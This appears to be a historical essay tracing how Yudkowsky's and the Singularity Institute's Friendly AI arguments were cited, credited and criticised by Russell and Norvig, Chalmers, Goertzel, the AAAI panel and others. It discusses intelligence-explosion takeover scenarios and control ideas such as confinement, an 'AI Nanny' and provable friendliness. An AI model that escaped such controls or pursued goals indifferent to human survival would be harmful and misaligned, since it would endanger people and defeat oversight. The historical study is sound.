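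Russell and Norvig most likely added their own conclusion to Yudkowsky's view, drawing it from his premises in terms they had already taught. "He asserts" applies only to the sentence about designing friendliness in from the start. The next sentence begins "Thus the challenge is", with no indication of whose conclusion it is, and after that they write "We can't just give a program a static utility function". The examples that follow are also theirs. Even so, most students would take the whole paragraph as a summary of Yudkowsky, because nothing in it marks where his view ends and theirs begins.

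### What the citation did

By January 2013, Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* credited Yudkowsky with the term and explained the idea by quoting Russell and Norvig's paragraph, including the sentence about mechanism design, the least accurate in the textbook's account. Readers would learn from a leading textbook that the central problem of Friendly AI was mechanism design, which Yudkowsky had not named. This is the clearest case of a work that took its account of Friendly AI from the textbook.

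People close to the institute valued the mention mainly as a sign of respectability. One commenter on the 2011 post called the mention the biggest boost to the legitimacy of Friendly AI that he could think of. Between April 2011 and January 2014, eleven other LessWrong posts and comments linked to that post. One was a 2012 reply to Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator who had published a long criticism of the institute.

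The institute used the passage in the same way. In *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, MIRI's staff noted how much more space the textbook gave extinction than the other risks, reproduced the paragraphs on Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and welcomed the "mainstream academic exposure" for the institute's work. They did not correct the mechanism-design sentence or say that Yudkowsky saw the problem differently. The comparison of space was accurate but flattering, since only a small part of the three and a half pages was about the institute's work.

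The citation was also a weaker endorsement than these readers hoped. In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that when the third edition appeared, the people worried about superhuman AI were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He dated his own conviction that the issue belonged in the mainstream to 2013. He and Norvig had therefore judged Yudkowsky's argument worth teaching about four years before Russell came to regard the subject as possibly the most important one facing humanity.

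Other authors drew on the chapter directly. Chalmers cited it in 2010. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a 2014 article by Muehlhauser and Bostrom in a philosophy journal, quotes the chapter's best-known line, that an AI "does not love you, nor does it hate you", but can use your atoms for something else. The quotation reverses Yudkowsky's order, which put hate before love.

Yudkowsky's other chapter in the Oxford volume, "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks", surveys psychologists' findings about errors of judgement. He urged readers to start with it because he thought bias did most harm where evidence was thin. Russell and Norvig seem not to have cited it. They refer to "Yudkowsky (2008)" without the letter normally added to distinguish two works by the same author from the same year. They also had less need of it than of his chapter on AI. Yudkowsky himself called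 cognitive biases settled science, on which a writer need only quote the literature, and scholars can cite the original experiments for a particular bias. On catastrophic risk from AI, he had found "no existing major works to cite" as of January 2006, and three years later there were still very few formally published sources on Friendly AI.

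## 2009 to 2012: Chalmers's singularity paper and the replies to it

David Chalmers, a philosopher who works mainly on consciousness, spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in New York in 2009. A year later he published *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a 59-page article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He writes there that the invitation to speak spurred him to think further about ideas that had interested him since he was a student. He also thanks Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, for comments. The institute thus gave him an occasion to write and two early readers, but a count of citations would not show this.

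In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recalled that he began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University, so he did not get the idea from the institute. He believed he had thought of it himself but suspected that others had influenced him, and he had certainly come across it in Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky also had an earlier source. In a 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he described coming across the idea of the singularity in a library copy of Vernor Vinge's story "True Names" and deciding at once what to do with his life.

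### The argument in premises

Good had made his case in a paragraph. Chalmers split it into steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

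1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

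Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on people creating AI by a method they can easily improve. Although ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children, whereas programmers can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms.

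The third premise comes from Good, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that made it, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above where it started. Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects even among humans, and says that Turing gave us the computer while an average person gives us nothing of importance. This is only one example, and it overstates what Turing's own ability achieved, since he had colleagues and a body of mathematics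 to build on.

Yudkowsky had already written about this threshold. The Oxford chapter makes the comparison with the Chicago reactor, and a 2007 web page describes each improvement triggering, on average, more than one other. Chalmers cites both texts, but for other points. Anyone who knows some mathematics would ask whether a feedback process grows or dies away, so this is not uncredited use. It is more surprising that he doesn't mention Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about the speed of self-improvement, which depends on the assumption Chalmers calls the most crucial in his argument. He does cite a later post from the blog where the debate took place.

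Chalmers also found a way to make the argument without a single measure of intelligence, which many psychologists reject. The argument requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and other abilities that increase with it. The objection that "intelligence" is meaningless therefore doesn't refute the argument. This added to what Good and Yudkowsky had written, and philosophers could test it without having followed the online discussion.

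### The citations, one by one

The reference list in Chalmers's paper has fifty entries, thirteen of which give a web address. Four of the fifty are by Yudkowsky. Bostrom also has four, one of them co-written, and only Chalmers has more. Three of Yudkowsky's entries are web pages: an essay from 1996, a page from 2002 on confining an AI, and "Three Major Singularity Schools" from 2007. The fourth is the Oxford chapter. *Creating Friendly AI* appears in two footnotes but not in the list. The list includes two blog posts, one by Hanson and one by the statistician Cosma Shalizi.

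| Item | What Chalmers cites it for | Kind of citation |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1996 essay | A short statement of the speed explosion, and a predicted date | Engaged |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 page | Further reading on confining an AI | Passing |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 page | Three meanings of "singularity" | Stated but not used |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 chapter | The aim of provably friendly AI | Engaged |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | A longer treatment of how to constrain an AI's values | Passing in note 17, with a brief objection in note 25 |
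| Hanson, 2009 blog post | The view that law-abiding AI matters more than shared values | Engaged |
| Shalizi, 2007 blog post | The view that general intelligence is a statistical artefact | Stated but not used |

Chalmers gives the wrong title for Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, calling it "Staring at the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) called it "Staring Into The Singularity" in *Sites*, a mailing-list message of 18 November announcing two new web pages, and he used the same title again in 1998. The error also appears in the copy of Chalmers's paper on his own website, so the journal did not introduce it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* makes the same mistake.

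Chalmers quotes the essay's words accurately. Papworth (2005) had copied out the same passage five years earlier in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. In the passage, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once the workers are AIs, each doubling halves the time until the next, so the intervals are two years, one year, six months and so on, which add up to four years.

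Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, which is slightly off. In the passage Papworth copied, 2021 is the year in which computing speed catches up with an estimate of the brain's processing power, and by the essay's arithmetic the singularity would come about four years later. The year Chalmers gives for the essay is also somewhat uncertain. The *Timeline* commenter could find no version older than one updated in 2000, so Chalmers may have been quoting a revised text under its original date.

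Chalmers points out in a footnote that the page for Yudkowsky's 1996 essay is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the date or the argument from hardware trends. In the main text Chalmers rejects that argument himself, because he thinks the main obstacle to AI is software. The article therefore discusses this essay more fully than most of Yudkowsky's other texts, although Yudkowsky wrote it at seventeen, nearly four years before the institute existed. Its announcement promised an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible, a position far from the one he later held.

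The 2007 page started as a post on the institute's blog, but Chalmers lists it only as a page on Yudkowsky's website, where the blog appears under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog. He correctly summarizes the page's three schools of thought. One expects change to keep accelerating, another thinks nobody can predict what happens after machines surpass us, and a third expects an intelligence explosion. He leaves out Yudkowsky's argument that the moderate versions of these views support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, if nobody can predict anything after AI surpasses us, nobody can extrapolate computing trends to 2099 either. Yudkowsky complained about people who mashed the three views together, and Chalmers comes close to doing so when he describes a "loose sense" of "singularity" in which faster and faster change has unpredictable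 consequences. But Chalmers then sets that sense aside and uses the word only for Good's intelligence explosion, so this doesn't weaken his argument.

Chalmers cites the 2008 chapter as an example of the call for "provably friendly AI". As he describes it, designers would prove that a system, and every system it goes on to create, will always keep certain benign values. He thinks it is optimistic to expect the first AI to be built this way, but he keeps the idea as an ideal to aim for. His response is fair, but the claim he responds to is somewhat stronger than the chapter's, which suggests formal proof without developing the idea.

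Writing in a philosophy journal, Chalmers answers Hanson's blog post more fully than he answers most of the institute's texts. He summarizes its claim in a sentence and replies that an AI much more powerful than us, with different values, would have little reason to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

### Notes 7 and 17

*Creating Friendly AI* is the document Chalmers recommends most strongly, but he gives it the least complete reference. In note 17 he describes it as a book-length web document by the Singularity Institute and says that it discusses most of the section's issues "in much more depth". He gives no date or web address and doesn't name Yudkowsky as its author. The document isn't among the four Yudkowsky entries in the reference list, so a citation count based on reference lists would miss it.

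In note 25, Chalmers lists seven maxims, among them to go slowly and to give an AI human-friendly values. He refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for more specific maxims. He also makes the good objection, though only in half a sentence, that those maxims need a particular goal-based design, which may not be how people first reach AI.

Chalmers also sends readers to a position Yudkowsky had dropped. He notices that the 1996 essay was obsolete but gives no such warning about *Creating Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky had disowned in a 2006 mailing-list exchange with Hibbard that a philosopher could easily have missed. Chalmers could have cited the 2004 CEV document instead, but it is not in his reference list. It would have been useful to him, because he warns that a machine told to fulfil human values might do so by changing them, and he observes that people want some things they would,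 on reflection, prefer not to want. Yudkowsky built CEV around the same distinction between what people want and what they would want on reflection, but the distinction is an old one in philosophy, so the resemblance does not show that Chalmers took it from him.

In note 7, Chalmers acknowledges more generally that others had discussed his main themes many times, especially in non-academic circles. He identifies these circles in the main text as internet forums, popular books and media, and workshops organized by the institute. He aimed to analyse some of those themes, perhaps strengthen their foundations, and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists.

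Together, the two notes rule out uncredited use. Chalmers cites *Creating Friendly AI*, so the fourth condition fails for anything he took from it, and he claims no originality for the themes. But readers can't trace a particular thought to its source. For example, Chalmers writes that if a powerful AI values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, we can't expect humans to survive in the long run. Yudkowsky had made the same point in the Oxford chapter, in the line about an AI that neither loves nor hates you. Chalmers gives no source for the sentence. He may have meant note 17 to cover it, but that note also lists Omohundro, who had argued something similar, and Chalmers could well have worked it out alone.

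The Australian National University's research database lists 427 citations of Chalmers's article. Anyone who took the point about neutral machines from it would naturally cite Chalmers for that point.

Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the journal's symposium on the article is an early example of Chalmers's general credit being lost. Awret, the guest editor, repeats two of Chalmers's specific credits, to Vinge for the word "singularity" and to John Campbell for a 1932 story about machines that design better machines, along with his list of academics who had written on the subject. He never names Yudkowsky, and he mentions the institute only in a quotation from Chalmers, as an organizer of workshops. Awret fairly calls Chalmers the first to give a detailed and comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity, but his readers would not learn that a book-length treatment of one of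 its main problems already existed. Chalmers's general credit was honest, but it was too vague to be repeated even in a sympathetic summary by someone who had worked closely with him.

### The symposium

Chalmers and Awret planned the symposium at a party during the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a talk on the singularity. The journal printed a call for responses after the article, and the responses filled two special issues in 2012, with 26 contributions. By Chalmers's count, nine contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers. One contributor, Shulman, worked at the institute.

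Chalmers sorted the contributions by their attitude to the claim that a singularity is likely. About four wholeheartedly supported it, eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it. He also sorted them by subject. Only three, by Ben Goertzel, Hanson and Roman Yampolskiy, were mainly about how to make a singularity turn out well, which was the institute's own concern.

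Continuing the argument of his blog post, Hanson thought a conflict between humans and machines would resemble the ordinary conflict between generations. He thought people could handle it by familiar means, such as contracts in which the old pay the young to keep certain loyalties. This directly challenges the idea behind Friendly AI, that everything depends on the machine's values. Chalmers replied that humans might have too little to offer in payment and that machines might have no reason to respect human law, and he pointed to past invasions of one human society by another. He concluded that getting the machines' values and motives within an appropriate range would be crucial even on Hanson's plan. Yudkowsky had been arguing much the same since 2001, but Chalmers reached this conclusion without citing him.

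Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and criticized the institute's central argument in 2010. In the symposium he proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine slightly more intelligent than humans, with surveillance powers, that would hold back more advanced AI until people understood it better. Yudkowsky instead wanted researchers to solve the safety problem first. Chalmers objected that the Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so someone would probably build a more intelligent AI without the safeguards before the Nanny was ready.

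Yampolskiy wrote about keeping an AI confined. Chalmers was especially interested to see him trace the subject to a 1973 paper on computer security by Butler Lampson, which is much older than anything the institute published on it.

The writer Pamela McCorduck raised another difficulty for Friendly AI. In Awret's summary, she argued that human values are too varied to be captured by simple constraints built into a machine. Yudkowsky had an answer in CEV, which requires that people's improved wishes largely agree, but a commentator who relied on Chalmers's references would not have come across it.

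Other contributors had little interest in the institute's subject. Marcus Hutter took an intelligence explosion seriously and asked what it would look like from inside and outside, but left aside how to make it safe. Daniel Dennett mostly set the singularity aside and read Chalmers's article as a mystery story whose real subject was Chalmers's view of consciousness. He thought our dependence on the internet was a more important topic. According to Chalmers, Dennett's one concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too centred on humans. Jesse Prinz raised a puzzle about simulation: if superintelligence is likely, we are probably already living in a simulation run by superintelligent beings, who may destroy us before we become a threat to them.

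Drew McDermott, who had commented on a draft of the article, rejected its argument. He objected that a series of ever smaller improvements would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already ruled this out, because each machine in the series must exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. The reply is formally correct, but McDermott can still doubt that such a series would ever exist, as Chalmers admits. McDermott also thought that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war was a more important subject. Chalmers answered him and Dennett together, writing that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it, and that this leaves millions to think about the environment.

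Chalmers found that only three of the seven outright sceptics dealt with his premises in any detail. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the whole argument might depend on it. Awret's summary suggests that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander touched on the thesis by arguing that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability.

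### What changed in Chalmers's reply

Shulman and Bostrom's reply had the closest tie to the institute and the clearest effect on Chalmers. They examined his argument that since evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, and they pointed out a gap. Even if intelligent life appeared on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how hard it is for intelligence to evolve would be living on such a planet, so its appearance here is little evidence of how hard it was.

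They then tried to repair the argument. One repair uses animals such as octopuses, which evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors. We could exist and ask the question even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so their intelligence is better evidence that evolution can readily produce it. Another repair uses the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle of probability that favours theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there will be many more observers, so our existence counts in favour of the theory that it does.

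Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to both repairs. But their objection, together with the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky's doubt about the complexity of evolution, persuaded him that it was best to give the argument a secondary role and rest the first premise mainly on simulating the brain. He left I. J. Good's reasoning and the other premises unchanged. The journal article, which one of the institute's researchers wrote with an Oxford philosopher, thus had more influence on his case than *Creating Friendly AI*, which had received a recommendation in a footnote.

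The reply also contains new information about Yudkowsky's influence on the original article. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he had first heard explicitly of the "singularity" in 1997, without saying where. In 2012 he added that he had discovered the term on Yudkowsky's website, and that he had been fascinated by an idea he first encountered there, a combined explosion in which machines become both faster and more intelligent.

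That idea is prominent in the 2010 article. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years, as it experiences them, to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could continue without limit, infinitely many generations would follow within four ordinary years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. He credits Good for the explosion of intelligence and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff for the explosion of speed, and quotes Yudkowsky's short version of the latter, but he doesn't credit anyone for combining the two.

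Chalmers says he had access to an earlier text with the same specific idea. He doesn't say which page he read, so the date depends on his memory, though Yudkowsky had announced the 1996 essay the previous November. This is not quite uncredited use, because Chalmers quotes that essay just before he explains the combination. He credited Yudkowsky with a related idea, then added the missing acknowledgement two years later. As far as the reply shows, nobody had asked him to.

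Chalmers made a more formal correction for Dennett. He apologized in a footnote for not citing Dennett's 1978 essay "Where Am I?", which had influenced his own discussion of moving a mind into a computer, and added it to the bibliography. Yudkowsky's website appears on the first page of the reply, but the bibliography lists nothing Yudkowsky wrote.

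## 2009 to 2014: criticism and silence from AI researchers and other academics

Eight AI researchers contributed to the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article, but they were answering a philosopher in a philosophy journal. Elsewhere, Ben Goertzel criticized the institute's argument premise by premise, and a panel of leading researchers rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion without giving reasons. Most AI researchers published nothing about the institute in these years, which could mean that they disagreed, were uninterested or had never heard of it.

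### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute helped Goertzel's company Novamente pay for the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. He gave up the title after the institute dropped OpenCog, but stayed on as an adviser. Commenters on one of his blog posts told him they hoped OpenCog would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. In a later post, in October 2010, he wrote "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, republished it.

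The Scary Idea, as Goertzel worded it, is that anyone who develops advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, but not that this was likely. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for the idea, so he put one together himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
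2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is fairly likely.
4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

He found the first claim reasonably plausible. He disputed the second, arguing that human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so they can't be very fragile. This is a weak reply, because the people who held those different values all had human brains, and an AI would not. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no firm view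 on the fourth claim.

Goertzel's best point was that showing that something is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. Yudkowsky's comparison with the Chicago reactor is open to this objection. For a chain of claims to be "highly likely", each step must also be very probable. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of a hard takeoff, an 80% chance that it would produce an AI without human values, and an 80% chance that such an AI would destroy humanity. The chance of all three is only about 51%. To reach 90%, each step would need a probability of about 97%.

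He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. Nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a precise goal, and he called CEV "very science-fictional and incredibly infeasible". His own design, GOLEM, might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to build. Yudkowsky also considered the goal an unsolved problem, but he thought it should be solved before anyone built a general AI.

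Goertzel wanted to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and develop a theory of AI ethics by studying them. He recognized that this plan would look reckless to anyone who expected an early system to rapidly become far more intelligent. The plan therefore depended on his view that progress would be gradual, but he gave no more argument for that view than he had found for the opposing one.

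In the post, Goertzel named CEV and repeated Yudkowsky's point that "value is complex", but he didn't mention any institute document by title. He also listed Bostrom among the informed people who rejected the Scary Idea, without giving a source. Even so, he engaged with the institute's position more fully than most of the academics who cited it.

The institute's director, Muehlhauser, took up the disagreement with Goertzel in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) began with their points of agreement, including that humanity was on a risky course. Muehlhauser's statement of the institute's case was more cautious than the Scary Idea, the claim of near-certain disaster that Goertzel had attacked. He wrote that there was "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could"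 destroy everything people value. Goertzel thought the second claim almost obvious, but they still disagreed about whether to build a general AI before solving Friendly AI.

### The critics in *Singularity Hypotheses*

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made the same case at greater length in a chapter of the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. The book is dated 2012, but the institute announced its publication in April 2013. Most chapters come with short critical responses, some of them by Yudkowsky and the former staff member Michael Anissimov, according to MIRI's *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013). The institute's researchers also faced named critics in the book.

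Robin Hanson's response follows Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter in *The Singularity Hypothesis*. As in the Chalmers symposium, he saw only the ordinary conflict between generations, and he expected faster change to worsen it whether or not the descendants were artificial. His response rebuts a specific institute text, but it assumes that machines would differ from us only as much as strange descendants might.

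*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) also has a six-chapter part called "Skepticism". Much of it criticizes ideas other than the institute's. Theodore Modis disputed the ever-steeper curves of technological progress associated with Ray Kurzweil. Diane Proudfoot compared Kurzweil's and Hans Moravec's hopes for immortality in software to religious faith. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti came closer to the institute's concerns. They accepted that human-like AI was possible in principle, but thought the recent history of AI and neuroscience pointed towards a slowdown rather than an explosion.

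Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, and his co-authors made the harshest charge, that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning they believe on faith alone. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, the abstract for their chapter, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) classified beliefs about weighty, unseen things by what supports them, and found neither rational argument nor observation behind belief in the singularity. They added that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz had little respect for fideism. The abstract names several philosophers of religion but nobody who believes in the singularity, and no institute text.

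The charge of relying on faith is hard to sustain against the institute. By 2011 Chalmers had set out the argument in numbered premises, and the Oxford chapter had been in print for three years. Even if those arguments were bad, a person who believes something because of a bad argument isn't relying on faith. In their full chapter, Bringsjord and his colleagues accepted that machines might eventually process far more information than people do, but said that this would involve no fundamentally new functionality. The institute's case doesn't depend on new functionality, because a machine that could do only what human engineers do, but thousands of times faster, would be enough to worry Yudkowsky.

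### The AAAI panel

The first sceptical chapter reprints a 2009 report. In 2008, Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. Several of them presented their conclusions that July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, according to its programme (IJCAI 2009).

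Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One group of members suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term problems. They also wanted scientists to explain why they were not worried, but the report doesn't include an explanation. The report was an interim one, and the final version might have included it, but according to the abstract of Springer's reprint, the final version had still not appeared.

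The panel dismissed the institute's central claim, but not every concern behind it. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to study how likely it was. The panel also agreed that methods for verifying how complex systems will behave are valuable, which Yudkowsky would have welcomed.

Horvitz and Selman never name the institute in their report. They write that panel members reviewed earlier work on the possibility of an intelligence explosion but don't say whose, so some members may have read Yudkowsky. They divide popular opinion between utopians, with Kurzweil as the example, and people who fear robots because of novels and films. Yudkowsky fits neither group, because he argued in non-fiction that AI would turn out either very well or very badly depending on its design.

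Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, that warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed "too alarmist" to the panel. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. On his account, progress in the field did more to change opinion than anything the institute wrote.

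Some researchers heard of the subject from newspapers. In January 2013 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price wrote in the *New York Times* that the possible dangers of a singularity deserved study. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, replied that he was not remotely worried, and mentioned that he had toiled for months on an AI algorithm. He introduced the singularity as "the idea, I guess" that intelligent machines would build more intelligent ones, which suggests that he didn't know the literature well.

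### What Kruel's interviews can show

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who had donated to the institute, emailed AI researchers to find out what they thought. His *Interview series on risks from AI*, which he began in 2011, lists 36 people, though AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37. AI Impacts classified 27 of them: ten worked on general AI, thirteen worked on other kinds of AI, one was a futurist and three fit none of these categories. The interviewees included Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

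The final version of Kruel's questionnaire had six questions. He asked when AI would match humans at science and programming, how much harder it would be to surpass them, and whether machines would eventually outperform people at academic research. He also asked how likely an AI was to improve itself rapidly to vastly superhuman ability, how important it was to study the risks first, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. He did not ask whether people had heard of the institute, so we can't tell from his interviews how many had.

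There is only scattered evidence of what AI researchers knew or thought of the institute. Kruel wrote in a comment on his *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that many of the experts knew the idea of making AI safe and that "some even heard about SI", meaning the institute. One told him they were of course familiar with LessWrong, the institute's goals and Yudkowsky's prominence. Richard Loosemore, who worked on general AI, criticized the institute by name for its devotion to techniques that in his view made a provably friendly AI impossible. He considered the task essential and thought it would be easy with other techniques.

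In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Nilsson said he had looked at LessWrong and called its goals "extremely important". But when Kruel asked about awareness of the risks, Nilsson named Omohundro, Wallach and Allen, and two writers on robot ethics, but not Yudkowsky or the institute. The computer scientist Peter Gacs had also glanced at LessWrong and thought that Kurzweil's books had influenced it. Kruel's email named the site, so both men may have first visited it because he wrote to them.

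Most of the researchers who answered were unworried. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, put the chance of extinction from badly made AI at zero and called the idea ludicrous. Nilsson put it at 0.01% this century, although he gave a 90% chance that a human-level AI would become superintelligent within five years. Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher, thought the public was already "hypersensitive". He complained in Kruel's *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* that after every demonstration of his group's robots, someone asked whether they were the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

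Some people did give arguments, mostly against the phrase "provably friendly", which Kruel used in his earlier questions. Pei Wang, who was building a general AI, replied that a learning system's behaviour depends on its experience, so people would have to educate it to be friendly. He added that nobody had asked the Wright brothers to prove airplanes safe before building one. J. Storrs Hall compared the demand for proof to requiring proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin. Both objections work better against a guarantee of good behaviour than against Yudkowsky's suggestion of proving only that an AI's changes to itself preserve its goals. Kruel didn't explain the difference in his question, and one LessWrong reader admitted not knowing what "provably friendly" meant despite having read several posts about it. Kruel later replaced the question.

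Kruel's sample was not representative either. He wrote to well-known researchers, people he found by searching for technical terms, and people LessWrong readers suggested, and he published only the answers he had permission to use. Marvin Minsky, the first person he contacted, never replied. Eleven others either declined to answer or did not want their answers published. Several said the subject was outside their expertise, one cited an employer's policy, and another thought such speculation was best left to science-fiction writers. Participants could read what LessWrong commenters said about them, and one told Kruel that the readers evidently thought he was an idiot. Kruel's emails also affected the awareness of the risks that he was trying to measure, because he wrote them partly to raise it.

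### Karnofsky and the missing endorsements

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the lack of outside support as evidence against the institute. GiveWell had written about the institute two years earlier, after readers asked whether to donate. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) was by a writer who then knew the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversation with Michael Vassar, the institute's president.

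In a May 2012 LessWrong post, Karnofsky argued that if the institute had made a good case for such enormous claims, it should have more impressive endorsements. People had mentioned Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel to him as supporters, but he had seen no public statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views.

Yudkowsky's reply was mainly about Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", software that gives advice but doesn't act on it. He pointed out that Russell and Norvig had discussed the dangers of AI without offering tool AI as an obvious solution. This was a fair answer to the proposal, but it didn't show that Russell and Norvig endorsed the institute's views, since they could discuss a danger in a textbook without agreeing with the institute about it. Muehlhauser conceded more. He thought most of Karnofsky's objections were either correct, especially those about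 the institute's past organizational competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly argued in writing.

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser had already said that the institute's shortage of journal papers was his largest concern when he first became involved. He changed his mind because most of the work on a journal paper came after the author had written up the main ideas, and he thought the staff should spend that time on new problems. He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with the conceptual work already done.

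Karnofsky's inference is therefore weaker than it looks, because scholars could hardly endorse arguments that the institute had not written up in a form they would normally read. But the institute had chosen to work this way, and publication alone might not have persuaded them. Goertzel had read the online material and was still unconvinced, and Wang had a poor opinion of the institute's arguments when he discussed them with Muehlhauser in 2012.

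### A law review and a conference panel

The legal scholar John McGinnis was more receptive. In "Accelerating AI", a 2010 essay in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, he argued that the American government should fund research on friendly AI rather than try to restrict AI by regulation. He suggested following the model of the National Institutes of Health, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists choosing projects that would both advance AI and include suitable safeguards. McGinnis adopted the institute's aim but disagreed with it about government funding, noting that the institute generally wanted to keep government out of the work.

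Researchers writing for the main AI conferences had little occasion to cite the institute. Technical papers on AI as a danger to humanity appeared mostly at the conferences on artificial general intelligence that Goertzel had founded. Yudkowsky presented his paper on complex values there in 2011, and at the same meeting Mark Waser proposed a form of universal benevolence as "simpler, safer, and wiser" than Friendly AI. Waser had also presented a safe ethical system for machines at an AAAI symposium in 2009, but that was a small specialist meeting. The main proceedings of AAAI and IJCAI seem to have carried no comparable debate about the institute's work, though a paper on another subject may have cited it in passing.

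According to MIRI, Stuart Russell organized a panel on the impacts of AI at IJCAI in 2013 and spoke alongside Henry Kautz, Joanna Bryson, Anders Sandberg and Sebastian Thrun. None of the speakers came from the institute. Thrun had been a member of the sceptical AAAI panel, and Sandberg was a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford.

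## 2007 to 2014: ideas from blog posts and drafts in philosophy and logic journals

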